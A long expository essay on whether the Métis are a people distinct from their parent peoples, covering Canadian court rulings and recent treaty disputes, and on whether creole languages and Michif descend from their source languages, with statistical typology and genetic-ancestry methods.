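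The most important change was to the date used to test a claim. In *Van der Peet* (1996), the same court had limited Aboriginal rights to practices that were integral to an Aboriginal society before it met Europeans. No Métis community could meet that standard on its own, since none existed then. Ontario argued that Métis rights must therefore derive from what their Indian ancestors had done before contact. The judges rejected this because it would deny the Métis their full standing as a people with rights of their own. They moved the date from first contact to "effective control", when Europeans established political and legal control over a particular area, and asked which practices had been integral to the Métis community before then. Around Sault Ste. Marie, where Britain had discouraged settlement until it wanted the land for mines and timber, control came just before 1850. The Ojibwe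 had also hunted for food there, but that made no difference, since the practice was integral to the Métis way of life as well.

The judgment is as close as any court has come to saying that a people formed from mixture is not merely a branch of its parent peoples. But the judges also wrote that Métis rights rest on a direct relationship to the country's original inhabitants as well as on continuity with earlier Métis. So descent from Indigenous people helps explain why the Métis count as Aboriginal, while the content of their rights comes from what they did after they had become Métis.

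### The wider meaning in *Daniels*

Thirteen years later the same court used the word "Métis" much more loosely. In *Daniels v. Canada (Indian Affairs and Northern Development)* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the Métis and "non-status" Indians, whom the government does not register, are "Indians" under section 91(24) of the Constitution Act, 1867. That section lets Parliament legislate for "Indians". For years federal officials had told both groups that the constitution kept Ottawa from legislating for them, while provinces had often turned them away because they considered them Ottawa's concern.

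Much of their evidence was about how officials had treated the Métis. In 1894 the government extended its ban on selling liquor to Indians to anyone who followed "the Indian mode of life", because the mounted police could not tell the groups apart. It also sent many Métis children to Indian residential schools. A judge who investigated reserve membership in Alberta in 1944 found that officials had recognised the rights of "Halfbreeds" whenever they needed to extinguish Indian title to a territory. The Court also cited the 1850 treaties as an example of officials treating Métis as Indians, although in *Powley* it had stressed that one of those treaties excluded the Métis as a group. Both can be true if officials refused to deal with the Métis as a group but let individuals into the treaties through the Indian bands.

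The judges in *Daniels* saw no need to say who is Métis. They wrote that the word could mean the historic community at Red River or serve as a general term for anyone of mixed European and Aboriginal heritage. They dropped the *Powley* requirement of community acceptance for section 91(24), since that section only settles which government may make laws, whereas section 35 protects rights that historic communities hold. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Review of Daniels v Canada (Indian Affairs and Northern Development)* explains that the decision gave no one new rights and did not oblige Parliament to pass any law. Many people nevertheless took it as a ruling that mixed ancestry was enough to make someone Métis.

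### Andersen's objection to defining the Métis by mixture

Chris Andersen, a Métis scholar at the University of Alberta, had already attacked this way of thinking in his 2014 book *"Métis"*. He argues that Canadian officials, courts and historians have treated "Métis" as a racial category, a mixed kind of person halfway between two unmixed kinds. But hardly any Indigenous people is unmixed, so mixture cannot be what sets the Métis apart. Many Cree and Ojibwe people have European ancestors, and Indigenous peoples intermarried with one another long before Europeans came, yet the Cree are still considered a people rather than a mixture.

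Andersen thinks politics sets the Métis apart. In his view they are a people because they acted as one at Red River and on the plains, through the hunt, Seven Oaks and the two resistances, and because other peoples dealt with them as one. He objects to the racial definition partly because it makes the Métis seem less Indigenous than their neighbours, as if European ancestry diluted them, and partly because it lets anyone who can find an Indigenous ancestor claim the name. He also criticizes *Powley* because the judges still started from mixed ancestry, even though they rejected it as a sufficient test. In a 2011 article he argued that historians of the upper Great Lakes had applied the name to communities that did not use it at the time, which casts doubt on whether the Powleys' own community was Métis.

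His point about membership seems right, and the Supreme Court's refusal to set a blood quantum is consistent with it. Yet mixture helped make the Métis a people. They could work as go-betweens because they had relatives on both sides, and their families had reason to marry one another because both parent societies regarded them as different. Mixture can explain how the Métis began without determining who is Métis today. His political standard may also be too strict. The judges in *Powley* observed that Métis groups have often lacked political structures, and a small community of fishers and hunters might know that it was neither Ojibwe nor French without ever having had a flag or a provisional government.

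### Claims from outside the homeland

Andersen's worry about distant ancestors applies to many people. Between 2006 and 2016, the number of people who identified as Métis in the census more than doubled in Quebec and the Atlantic provinces, far from Red River. New organisations there issue cards, and some have gone to court to claim hunting rights.

These groups do have arguments. The *Daniels* judges quoted a 1984 book which held that Canada has no single Métis people and that a distinct Métis community had formed at LaHave in Nova Scotia as early as 1650. *Powley* left room for several Métis peoples, and the royal commission described a Métis population in Labrador with its own early roots. Claimants add that their families, like those at Sault Ste. Marie, hid their origins to escape contempt, so a lack of records should not count against them. They also argue that *métis* is an ordinary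 French word to which the prairie Métis have no exclusive right.

The sociologist Darryl Leroux replied to many of these claims in his 2019 book *Distorted Descent*. He studied French-descended people in eastern Canada who had taken up an Indigenous identity and found that many relied on one seventeenth-century woman, or a very few. A family tree has 4,096 places twelve generations back, and one Indigenous ancestor among them reveals almost nothing about how the descendants have lived since. Many other French Canadians who have never thought of themselves as Métis could find the same women in their own trees. Leroux also reported that some of the organisations in Quebec began among white hunters who opposed land negotiations with the Innu, a First Nation. Jean Teillet, a retired lawyer who represented the Powleys and is a great-grandniece of Riel, takes a similar view. According to HeadTopics'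 *AFN Chief Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak Sparks Debate Over Métis Identity*, a summary of her CBC News interview, Teillet described middle-class white people in the east as masquerading as Indigenous and called it reverse assimilation.

Courts have mostly sided with the critics. In 2018 the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against Ghislain Corneau, who claimed a Métis right to keep a hunting camp on public land in the Saguenay region, because the evidence did not show a historic Métis community there. The date that helped the Powleys probably counts against many eastern claimants, because France and Britain took control of the St Lawrence valley and parts of the Atlantic coast early, and mixed families there had less time to become a separate community before they came under European law.

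None of this proves that the prairie Métis were the only Métis. A claim based on descent alone fails under every definition above except the loosest one in *Daniels*, but whether a community existed is a question of fact, and a claim that one did can succeed. On 17 December 2025 the federal government accepted that the North Slave Métis Alliance has section 35 rights. Its members descend from a historic Métis group around Great Slave Lake, well north of Red River (Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, *Canada and North Slave Métis Alliance celebrate key step toward reconciliation*, 2026). How its members will exercise those rights is still under discussion.

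### Treaties and quarrels in 2025 and 2026

Métis governments disagree about who is Métis. In 2002 the Métis National Council, founded in 1983 to represent the Métis across Canada, adopted a definition of citizenship that requires ancestors from the historic Métis homeland. In 2017 the Métis Nation of Ontario and the province announced that they had identified six more historic Métis communities in Ontario. The council put the Ontario body on probation in 2018 and suspended it in January 2020 for departing from the definition, but the suspension did not last. Global News' *Manitoba Métis ask Canada to defund Métis National Council* (2026) reports that the Manitoba, British Columbia and Saskatchewan organisations all withdrew over the same issue, leaving only Alberta and Ontario of the five members. The council also sued former leaders, staff and consultants over alleged misuse of funds. An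 Ontario judge dismissed the case in November 2025 and in May 2026 ordered the council to pay $11.8 million in costs, which could ruin it. The council is appealing. It still calls itself the national voice of the Métis, and in July it held a summit in Saskatoon with the Northwest Territory Métis Nation, which the Alberta and Ontario governments also attended (Métis National Council, 2026).

The federal government has meanwhile been making separate agreements with the provincial Métis bodies. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *The Powley decision* lists self-government agreements with Alberta, Ontario and Saskatchewan Métis in February 2023 and a treaty with the Manitoba Métis Federation on 30 November 2024. Bill C-53, which would have put the three self-government agreements into law, lost the support of some of the Métis groups it covered and then died when the government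 ended the parliamentary session in early 2025. First Nations had campaigned hard against the bill, and the Manitoba Métis had helped the First Nations in Ontario.

In February 2026 the government introduced a separate bill for the Manitoba treaty, Bill C-21. According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Canada introduces Bill for Self-Government Treaty with the Manitoba Métis Federation* (2026), it would be the first self-government treaty with a Métis government to take effect, and the constitution would protect it. The treaty recognises the federation as the government of the Red River Métis, with power to decide how it chooses leaders, how it runs itself and who its citizens are. It includes no land or hunting rights. It is nearly the reverse of *Powley*, where a community with no recognised government won the right to hunt. The treaty also comes close to what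 Andersen asked for, a relationship with a political people that sets its own membership, though only for the Métis of one historic centre.

The Assembly of First Nations, which represents chiefs across Canada, wants the bill withdrawn. Its national chief, Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak, said in April that the government had written it without consulting First Nations and that it threatened to put them at the bottom of a hierarchy of rights. Narcity's *Manitoba Métis president rebukes AFN chief over call for withdrawal of treaty* also reports that David Chartrand, the federation's president, called her statement fearmongering, and that the minister's spokesperson said officials had written to all 63 First Nations in Manitoba and offered to meet them. Since the treaty covers only the federation's internal affairs, the fear about land seems to concern later agreements more than this one. Walker (2026)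 reported in *Bill C-21 delay won't halt Red River Métis self-government, MMF says* that the House of Commons adjourned for the summer before the bill received second reading, and that Chartrand said the federation would keep building its institutions regardless.

Ontario and Saskatchewan are further behind. In August the Métis Nation of Ontario (2026) announced that its assembly had voted to consult members on a draft constitution and continue negotiating a treaty, with a possible vote on both in the second half of 2027. It added that the Federal Court had dismissed challenges by some Ontario First Nations to its 2023 agreement. *Inside this massive Indigenous festival where Metis heritage and self-government collide* (Bamford, 2026) describes talks about how Saskatchewan's Métis should govern themselves, held at the annual July festival in Batoche, where Riel's last stand ended.

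In October, Woodhouse Nepinak went further, saying that the federal rules on Indian status had produced a large group of people who call themselves Métis but probably have First Nations roots, and that some of them only want cards for hunting and fishing. Chartrand called the remarks racist. The first part of her claim has some truth, since the *Daniels* judges also noted that some people without status prefer to call themselves Métis. But it does not describe Red River, where people had called themselves Métis long before the Indian Act of 1876. According to HeadTopics, Teillet complained that the chief should have made that exception.

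### What became of the parent peoples

People can dispute whether the Métis are a mixture or a people in their own right because the peoples they formed from still exist. The Cree and the Ojibwe lost most of their land and many of their people to disease, hunger and the Canadian state in the nineteenth century, but they kept their own chiefs and signed their own treaties. The French of Quebec and the Scots hardly noticed that a few thousand of their men had helped to found another people.

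The Ojibwe of the upper Great Lakes seem to have regarded the Métis as a separate people at the time. According to the Métis Nation of Ontario's *Statement* (2026), a reply to Woodhouse Nepinak, Chief Shingwaukonse asked the Métis whether they wished to come under his protection or keep representing themselves, and he respected their choice to stay separate. The organisation is defending its own legitimacy, so it has chosen its examples with care. One of them is more complicated because the Métis entered a parent people's treaty, though under their own name. In 1875, with the support of the Ojibwe chiefs, the "Half-breeds of Rainy River and Rainy Lake" joined Treaty 3, which the Ojibwe of that area had made with Canada two years earlier.

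## Are creole languages descendants of the languages they came from?

Linguists have argued about creole languages much as Canadians have argued about the Métis. Some regard a creole as a branch of the European language that supplied most of its words, and others as a new language with no single parent. They also disagree about how much creoles retain of the languages their first speakers, most of them enslaved Africans, already knew.

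The question is hard partly because linguists usually draw the history of languages as a family tree, in which each language has one parent. Latin became French, Spanish and Italian because each generation learned it from the one before with small changes, and the changes differed from place to place. English took thousands of words from French after the Norman Conquest, yet linguists still call it Germanic because its most common words and much of its grammar came from the speech of the Anglo-Saxons. Creoles fit the tree less easily because much of their grammar looks different from that of the lexifier, the language that supplied most of their words.

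Much of the argument has been about Haitian Creole. It began to form in the late seventeenth century in Saint-Domingue, the French colony on the western side of Hispaniola. By 1789 planters there held nearly half a million people in slavery, most of them born in Africa, and only about thirty thousand people in the colony were white. Many of the captives who arrived while the creole was forming spoke Gbe languages, a closely related group from the coast of present-day Benin, Togo and eastern Ghana that includes Fongbe and Ewe. Kongo speakers, from Central Africa, were more numerous later. Linguists call the languages the captives already spoke the creole's substrate.

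### French learned from other learners

The French linguist Robert Chaudenson argued that French creoles developed from French as large numbers of people learned it from one another. France settled the Indian Ocean island of Réunion in the 1660s, and for about fifty years the colonists lived on small farms, where they worked alongside the few people they enslaved. Newcomers heard French all day and learned something close to it. Then planters turned to coffee and bought many more captives, who spent their days with other enslaved people and learned from them. Each wave of arrivals learned an approximation of French from the wave before, so the island's speech moved further from French without anyone intending to create a new language.

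The French they heard was also very different from written French. Sailors, soldiers and indentured labourers from western France spoke regional dialects, and often used several small words where standard French uses a verb ending. They might say that a man eating dinner was *après manger*, literally "after to eat", an expression that survives in Quebec. The grammar of a French creole looks much less foreign compared with this kind of speech.

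Chaudenson's best evidence is that the islands' languages match their settlement history. On Mauritius, which the French settled in 1721, enslaved people outnumbered colonists within about a decade, and Mauritian Creole differs from French much more than the speech of neighbouring Réunion does. If he is right, a creole continues its lexifier as French continues Latin, and the African languages died out on the islands after contributing little. But he gives learners' first languages so little influence that he has trouble explaining why some creole patterns look West African.

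### French words in a West African pattern

Claire Lefebvre, a linguist in Montreal, took nearly the opposite view in her 1998 book *Creole Genesis and the Acquisition of Grammar*. She argued that adults on the plantations had too little contact with French speakers to learn French grammar, so they kept the meanings and grammar of their own words and gave each one a new pronunciation, taken from a stretch of French they had heard. She called this relexification. Haitian *ansasinen* comes from French *assassiner*, "to murder", but, like the Fongbe verb *hù*, it can also mean "to mutilate".

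Her main evidence was a long comparison of Haitian and Fongbe grammar. For example, the Haitian sentence *Timoun yo t ap manje pen an* means "The children were eating the bread". The Fongbe forms below omit tone marks.

| Haitian | French source | Function in Haitian | Fongbe pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *timoun* | *petit monde*, "little people" | "child" | A noun with no article before it |
| *yo* | probably *eux*, "them" | Makes the noun plural | *lɛ*, after the noun |
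| *t* (short for *te*) | *était* or *été*, "was" or "been" | Puts the event in the past | *ko*, before the verb |
| *ap* | *après*, "after" | Shows that the action is in progress | *ɖo* before the verb and *wɛ* after it |
| *manje* | *manger*, "to eat" | "eat" | A verb with no endings for person or tense |
| *pen* | *pain*, "bread" | "bread" | A noun with no article before it |
| *an* (a form of *la*) | *là*, "there" | "the" | *ɔ*, after the noun |

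All seven words are French in origin, but the standard French sentence is *Les enfants mangeaient le pain*. French puts the articles before their nouns, and one verb ending shows that the subject is plural and the action was ongoing in the past. In Haitian, *manje* never changes, and small words in front of it give that information.

Haitian also follows a Fongbe rule when it leaves those small words out. *Timoun yo manje pen an* means "the children ate the bread", although nothing in it marks the past. A verb for a state, such as *konnen*, "know", refers to the present when it stands alone. Fongbe treats its bare verbs the same way, and French has no similar rule. Ewe uses one word both to make nouns plural and to mean "they", as Haitian does with *yo*.

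The sentence also contains evidence for Chaudenson. A colonist from western France could have said *les enfants étaient après manger*, which has the sources of *te* and *ap* in the same order as Haitian and with nearly the same meaning. French speakers also put *là* after nouns, as in *ce pain-là*, "that bread". Fongbe speakers, however, express an action in progress by putting the object before the verb, roughly "children the be-at bread eat". If Haitian were Fongbe with French labels, its object should come before the verb too. Lefebvre answered that speakers took the order of the main words from French and the order of the small grammatical words from their own languages. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because French can then account for any mismatch with Fongbe.

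The linguist Salikoko Mufwene gives another Haitian sentence that shows the same mixture. *Mennen timoun yo vini wè m*, "Bring the children to see me", is word for word "lead child the-plural come see me", with three verbs and nothing to join them. Mufwene notes in *Linguistic Hybridization in the Emergence of Creoles* (2022) that such strings are prominent in virtually all creoles that took most of their vocabulary from Western European languages, yet the basic order of subject, verb and object matches those languages.

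Another objection is that the people of Saint-Domingue spoke many African languages. A researcher with enough languages to choose from can find a source for almost any feature of a creole, which linguists call the "cafeteria principle". Lefebvre avoided this problem by comparing Haitian with one language throughout, but then she had to assume that speakers of other languages adopted the creole that Gbe speakers had made.

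On her account, Haitian Creole largely continues Gbe grammar and keeps mostly the sound of the words from French. Few Haitians would recognise their language in that description, but a people can inherit a grammar without knowing where it came from.

### A grammar supplied by children

Derek Bickerton thought that neither parent language supplied a creole's grammar. He worked in Hawaii, where sugar planters had recruited labourers from China, Japan, Portugal, Korea and the Philippines. The labourers talked to one another in a pidgin, which he argued in *Roots of Language* (1981) was too limited and too variable for children to learn as a first language. He believed that children born on the plantations filled the gaps from a grammar that all humans are born with, which he called the bioprogram.

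Bickerton's best evidence was that creoles resemble one another even when they formed far apart and from different languages. Many put markers before the verb for past events, future or imagined events, and actions in progress. In Hawaii Creole these are *bin*, *go* and *stay*, and in Haitian they are *te*, *ava* and *ap*. Bickerton found that when a creole combines the markers, they come in that order. Hawaii's plantations had no connection with Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), so an innate ability shared by all humans seemed a reasonable explanation.

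Later research in Hawaii's archives counted against Bickerton. Sarah Roberts found that most children of the first locally born generation spoke their parents' languages, and that the creole took shape mainly among the next generation. So the children who supposedly had only a pidgin usually had a complete language to draw on as well. Adults also used some of the new grammatical markers. The problem is greater in Saint-Domingue, where so many enslaved people died young and so few had surviving children that most early speakers must have been adults.

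A narrower comparison also suggests that speakers' choices mattered. *Measuring analyticity and syntheticity in creoles* compares Hawaii Creole and Tok Pisin, an English-lexifier language of Papua New Guinea, with other varieties. The two use separate grammatical words, such as *bin*, no more often than the other varieties, but they use far fewer endings. The study attributes this to how individual speakers expanded the grammar as the languages developed.

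Bickerton's theory comes closest to pure replacement. In this theory, a creole would get its words from its lexifier but its grammar from human biology, so the parent languages' grammars would not have been passed on to the children. Few linguists now accept this strong version, but many would accept a weaker one, in which children consistently used patterns that the adults around them used only some of the time.

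### Selection from a pool of features

Mufwene's own theory draws on all the others except Bickerton's. He compares a community's speech to a gene pool. When speakers of several languages have to talk to one another, their speech forms a common pool containing several ways of making a plural, placing an adjective or marking the past. Each learner picks up a different selection of these, mostly from people of the same age and occupation. Since people adjust to those they talk to, some variants spread and others drop out. Over time the remaining variants form a new system, which may combine them in ways that none of the older languages did.

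Two things affect which features end up in a creole. One is timing, since later arrivals have to fit into the pattern set by the first settlers. Mufwene calls this the founder principle, and it explains why Haitian Creole has a French vocabulary although French speakers were soon a tiny minority. The other is the structure of the population. Where planters housed Africans apart from Europeans, features of African languages were more likely to survive, because the learners practised their new language mostly with one another. Mufwene agrees with Chaudenson that creoles developed gradually, but he gives much more weight to the African languages.

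Mufwene's best evidence is the features for which the African and European languages had similar patterns. In Caribbean English creoles, *di bway big* means "the boy is big", with no verb "to be". He attributes this to West African languages, particularly those of the Kwa family (in which many linguists include Gbe), where words like "big" behave like verbs. But English also uses adjectives without "to be" in some sentences, such as "She arrived ready for the new job". Learners used to the African pattern would have noticed the English sentences that seemed to confirm it. The same may have happened with *te* and *ap* in Haitian, since French dialects and Gbe languages both had partial models for them.

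The theory's weakness is that it explains almost any result. Whichever feature survives must have won the competition, and researchers can rarely reconstruct the pool of competing features in 1700 well enough to have predicted the winner.

Mufwene concludes that a creole is an ordinary descendant of its lexifier, the language that supplied most of its vocabulary, and that it also continues parts of other languages. He thinks the same is true of English and French, because every language is a hybrid. He cites two linguists who trace several features of English, including the use of "will" for the future, to Old Norse, which Viking settlers brought to England.

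### Did the line of transmission break?

Sarah Thomason and Terrence Kaufman gave the best-known argument against putting creoles on the family tree, in *Language Contact, Creolization, and Genetic Linguistics* (1988). They argued that a language descends from an earlier one only through what they called normal transmission, in which people pass the language on whole, so that its vocabulary and grammar come mainly from the same source. Normal transmission allows for heavy borrowing, and for changes made by large groups who switch languages, as long as they acquire most of the new language. But in what they called abrupt creolization, people with no common language learned the words of the dominant language without its grammar, and quickly made a new language whose words and grammar have different histories. Thomason and Kaufman concluded that such a language has no parent in the sense in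 which Latin is the parent of French.

They did not deny that such a language has sources. In the terms used for peoples, the creole is a new beginning that inherited materials, rather like the Seminole Maroon villages Nancie Gonzalez described. It replaced the captives' languages locally, while French continued to be spoken in France and Fongbe in Benin.

Michel DeGraff, a Haitian linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the belief that creoles are a special kind of language "creole exceptionalism", and has described it as linguists' most dangerous myth. He argues that Haitian passes the tests linguists use to recognise any other daughter language. Its basic words come from French, and their sounds correspond regularly to French sounds. Many of its prefixes and suffixes also come from French, such as *-man* from *-ment*. Haitian even keeps the odd French word for eighty,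 *quatre-vingts* ("four twenties"), as *katreven*. DeGraff also thinks linguists have done harm by treating creoles as exceptional, since Haitian schools long taught in French to children who did not speak it.

Mufwene adds a historical reason for suspicion. Nineteenth-century scholars described creoles as European languages corrupted by people they considered inferior, but they did so inconsistently. The Dutch scholar D. C. Hesseling said of Negerhollands, a creole of the Virgin Islands, that people in the colonies had misshaped Dutch. He did not say this about Afrikaans, which had also moved a long way from the Dutch of the Netherlands but was spoken mainly by descendants of Dutch settlers.

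That history is a good reason to check the criteria, but it doesn't show that Thomason and Kaufman's criterion is wrong. It would exclude any language whose grammar and vocabulary came from different sources, whoever spoke it. In *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages* (2026), Peter Bakker of Aarhus University accepts that the processes of language change were the same in the past as now, but thinks unusual events can still lead to unusual languages. He considers it a mistake to equate forced displacement and forced labour with the smooth passing on of language in a stable society.

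According to Mufwene, creolists on both sides accept that creoles are hybrids. They differ on how much disruption there can be before a language no longer counts as a descendant. Celtic speakers in Gaul also gave up their language for Latin and learned it imperfectly, but the shift took several centuries, and French still has verb endings that come from Latin. Haitian keeps hardly any of the French endings. It seems more sensible to treat descent as a matter of degree than to look for a point at which it stops. By Thomason and Kaufman's criterion, the speech of Réunion might count as a descendant of French while Mauritian Creole did not, although people in similar circumstances created both.

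### The statistical tests

If creoles arose in a special way, they might also share a special kind of grammar. In *Creoles are typologically distinct from non-creoles* (2011), Bakker, Daval-Markussen and colleagues tested this on large samples. They used 97 grammatical features from a book on 18 creoles, and a separate set of 43 features that one of them, Mikael Parkvall, had compiled to compare the complexity of languages. They applied multiple regression and drew networks with a method biologists use to study relationships between species.

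Bakker, Sippola and Borchsenius (2017), in *Methods*, explain how researchers make these networks. The researcher makes a table with a row for each language and a column for each feature, and enters 1 if the language has the feature (such as tone) and 0 if it doesn't. A program calculates how much each pair of languages differs and draws a diagram that places similar languages close together. In the 2011 study, the creoles appeared in one part of the diagram and the other languages in the rest.

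Critics objected to the choice of languages and features. One redid the comparison with languages chosen on nearly the same principles and concluded that the separation could be an artefact of the selection. Others pointed out that most of the creoles had European lexifiers and West African substrates, so their similarities might come from shared ancestry. The dispute became bitter. In 2022 Felicity Meakins asked in the title of an article whether this research was "Empiricism or imperialism", and Bakker titled his reply "Empiricism against imperialism".

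Bakker had already answered many of the objections in a book he co-edited. Bakker (2017), in *Feature pools show that creoles are distinct languages*, reports that creoles separated from other languages in several datasets of 30 to 97 features. Four features were enough to tell them apart in a sample of about a hundred languages: a separate word for "not", a verb meaning "to have", an indefinite article that comes from the word for "one", and no verb endings for tense or aspect. The book's *Introduction* cautions that no single feature is unique to creoles or common to all of them, although they form a group when the features are taken together. Bakker also concedes one successful challenge, in which the linguist Harald Hammarström picked 12 features, 12 creoles and 12 other languages so that the creoles did not form a group.

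Bakker's chapter includes evidence from creoles with no European parent. Yilan Creole, in Taiwan, took most of its vocabulary from Japanese, and Nheengatu, in Brazil, developed from Tupinambá, an Indigenous language. In a comparison of 30 especially stable features, both grouped with the creoles, but Japanese and Tupinambá did not. If creoles resembled one another only because they had similar parents, these two should not have grouped with them. However, this evidence comes from only two languages, and linguists disagree about whether Nheengatu is a creole.

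In 2017, Damián Blasi, Susanne Maria Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath tried to separate the effects of ancestry and creolization. They compared 48 creoles on 41 features with 111 other languages, chosen from different families and regions to represent the world's diversity. They also grouped the creoles by broad ancestry, according to whether the lexifier was Germanic or Romance and whether the substrates were West and Central African or Austronesian (the family that includes Malay and the languages of Polynesia).

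Creoles resemble their ancestors in many features. English speakers can say "the man's house", with the owner first, while French speakers have to say "the house of the man". Among the creoles with a Germanic lexifier, 13 put the owner first, 3 put the owner second and 8 allow both. Among those with a Romance lexifier, 19 out of 23 put the owner second. In general, word order followed the lexifier, while the marking of tense and aspect, among other features, followed the substrate. The Haitian sentence about the bread shows roughly the same pattern.

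They then trained a statistical model to recognise creoles. It built a thousand decision trees, each on a different part of the data, and combined their answers. Of the languages it labelled as creoles, 96 per cent were creoles, and it found 92 per cent of the creoles in the sample. When they removed every feature for which their tests had found any link with ancestry, the figures fell to 76 and 85 per cent, still far better than chance.

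That result appears to favour Bakker, but they attributed it to their test, which could detect inheritance only where the ancestors differed. Nearly all the lexifiers have prepositions, so a creole that inherited its prepositions from French looks the same as one that developed them independently. The model's mistakes fitted this explanation. It misclassified English and Yoruba, a major West African language, as creoles, and it did not detect the creoles Angolar, of São Tomé, and Tayo, of New Caledonia, whose grammars are unlike those of most lexifiers and substrates. To show that creolization itself had produced a feature, they needed one that was the same in all creoles but varied among their ancestors, and they found none.

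They concluded that creoles inherit their grammar as other languages do, except that they have several ancestors. This implies that a creole continues its parent languages on both sides. Haspelmath also said in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances* that there is "no evidence for a pidgin stage in the history of these languages".

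He may have gone too far. In *Typologizing grammatical complexities*, the linguist Jeff Good models grammar as passing through a "bottleneck" on its way to a creole. Good expects the bottleneck to remove sets of forms that people must learn one by one, such as verb endings, and to let through patterns they can learn all at once, such as putting the verb before its object. A pidgin could therefore keep much of the lexifier's word order and lose nearly all of its endings. Many of the features that Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath compared are of the kind Good would expect to survive, and the three researchers acknowledged that their data did not cover word structure well. They showed that most of what they measured can be explained without a pidgin, but not that there was no pidgin. Bakker thinks their paper has major flaws, although he also considers its results compatible with his own view.

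In the most recent test, *Measuring the similarity between languages* (2026), Lara Rüter and Ingo Plag, the latter of whom also worked on the 2011 study, examined whether earlier results depended on the method or on gaps in the data. The main database of the world's languages lacks about 83 per cent of its possible entries. They compared 54 creoles with other languages on 21 features, 12 concerning nouns and pronouns and 9 concerning word order. They repeated the analysis on samples with no missing values and on samples with up to 30 per cent missing, using several methods of grouping languages as well as models that predict whether a language is a creole.

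The methods mostly agreed. Creoles and non-creoles tended to form separate groups, but the groups overlapped. The simplest predictive models classified languages with 96 per cent accuracy, whether the data had no missing values or many. That figure is hard to judge, because a model that labelled every language a non-creole would also do well in a sample with few creoles. The features that best predicted a creole were unmarked plurals, prepositions, adjectives before nouns, and subject-verb-object order. Rüter and Plag describe the differences as gradual but clear.

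Three of those four features concern word order, in which Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath found that creoles follow their lexifiers. A model that identifies creoles by these features may therefore be partly identifying languages with Western European ancestors. The newer work makes it harder to dismiss the grouping as an artifact of method, but the cause of the grouping remains about as uncertain as before.

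Knowing whether creoles form a distinct type would not settle the question of descent. English became a very different type of language in the Middle Ages, when it lost most of its old endings and fixed its word order, but it is still considered a descendant of Old English. Languages can also resemble each other without any common history. As Bakker, Sippola and Borchsenius point out, there are only a few possible ways to order a subject and a verb, so unrelated languages often use the same one. A distinct creole type would support the idea that creoles were transmitted in an unusual way, but Thomason and Kaufman's claim concerns where the words and the grammar came from, and the best evidence for that is still the history of particular languages.

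### Michif, a language with two parents

Michif, the language of some Métis families, is an example of descent from two languages that are both easy to identify. Its name is a form of the word "Métis", and it developed among the buffalo hunters of the Canadian plains in the early nineteenth century. Its noun phrases are largely French and its verbs are Cree. To say that a woman sees a dog, a Michif speaker uses French nouns with French articles, *la faam* and *li shyaen*, and the Cree verb *waapameew*, whose ending shows who is acting on whom.

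In his 1997 book *A Language of Our Own*, Bakker found that between 83 and 94 per cent of Michif nouns were French and between 88 and 99 per cent of the verbs were Cree. Numbers are almost all French, and words such as "this" and "that" are almost all Cree. Michif also keeps the gender systems of both languages. *Li shyaen*, "the dog", takes a French article because it is masculine and the Cree verb form for living beings because it is animate. Cree verbs are complicated, with many parts packed into one word, and Michif keeps this structure almost intact.

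Only people fluent in both French and Cree could have made Michif. The founders of a creole lacked a common language and lost most of the verb endings as they built one from what they could pick up, whereas the founders of Michif already shared two languages and lost very little. Bakker thinks Michif combines Cree verbs with French nouns because Cree verb stems are hard to separate from the parts around them, while French nouns are easy to move whole into another language. He explains the mixing itself by the founders' sense of being a new people. They could already talk to their French and Cree relatives, so they did not need Michif to deal with outsiders and used it among themselves.

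Michif has no place on the family tree either, according to Thomason and Kaufman, because its two halves have different histories. But it is odd to say that Michif has no parents, when anyone who knows French and Cree can identify what came from each. The fault seems to lie with the tree, which allows only one parent per language. Michif continues French in its nouns and Cree in its verbs, though it is identical to neither. Someone who knows only French can therefore recognize the things being discussed but not what happened to them.

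Michif became a language in its own right once children learned it at home, and by the twentieth century some of its speakers knew neither French nor Cree. Only part of the Métis nation ever spoke it. Many Métis spoke French, Cree or an English dialect from Red River, and some communities use the name Michif for their own varieties of French or of Cree. Few fluent speakers remain, and most are elderly. Their grandchildren usually speak English, which contributed only a small part of Michif's vocabulary.

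## Do ancestry and language pass on together?

Michif speakers passed their genes on to their grandchildren, but mostly not their language. Still, children are usually raised by relatives, so ancestry and language should be passed on together to some extent. Geneticists and linguists have tried to measure how closely the two are linked.

### What an ancestry percentage measures

Geneticists estimate ancestry from positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. Most of these variants occur in more than one population but are more common in some places than in others, so one might appear on 80 per cent of chromosomes in one region and 30 per cent in another. Geneticists can tell almost nothing about a person's origins from a single position but a good deal from several hundred thousand together.

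ADMIXTURE, a widely used program, sorts this information into clusters. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, but does not enter where anyone comes from. The program searches for the variant frequencies in each cluster, and each person's share in each cluster, that would make the observed DNA most probable. If K is 2 and the sample contains Africans, Europeans and people of mixed descent, the Africans have the largest shares in one cluster and the Europeans in the other. Researchers then report a mixed person's share in the first cluster as African ancestry.

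The percentage depends on K and on who is in the sample. Laurent, Szpiech and colleagues (2023), in *A genetic and linguistic analysis of the admixture histories of the islands of Cabo Verde*, ran the program on people from the archipelago, about 500 kilometres west of Senegal. With two clusters, Cabo Verdeans averaged 59 per cent in the African one, against 78 per cent for a sample of African Americans and 88 per cent for Barbadians. With six, a new cluster appeared that was nearly absent outside Cabo Verde and was strongest among people from five of the islands. The islands' populations had been small and isolated for so long that chance changes in the frequency of variants, which geneticists call drift, had made them genetically recognisable. The same DNA can therefore look like a mixture of two older populations or, with more clusters, like a population of its own.

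A cluster therefore doesn't prove descent from a particular ancestor, since it may reflect mixture with a population in the sample, mixture with one that nobody sampled, or common origins followed by drift. To identify sources more precisely, Laurent and colleagues also compared long stretches of Cabo Verdean DNA with those of living reference populations. The European stretches matched Iberians almost exclusively. Most of the African stretches matched the Mandinka of Senegal, and on four northern islands some matched the Wolof, also from that region.

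However, the reference populations have their own histories, and Laurent and colleagues discuss whether earlier movement between southern Europe and Africa could have confused their results. They cannot distinguish European DNA that Portuguese settlers brought to the islands from European DNA that African ancestors already carried. "59 per cent African" therefore means that 59 per cent of the genome resembles one set of living people more than another. It doesn't measure the share of ancestors who were African, because people inherit no DNA from most of their ancestors a dozen generations back.

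### Two calculations

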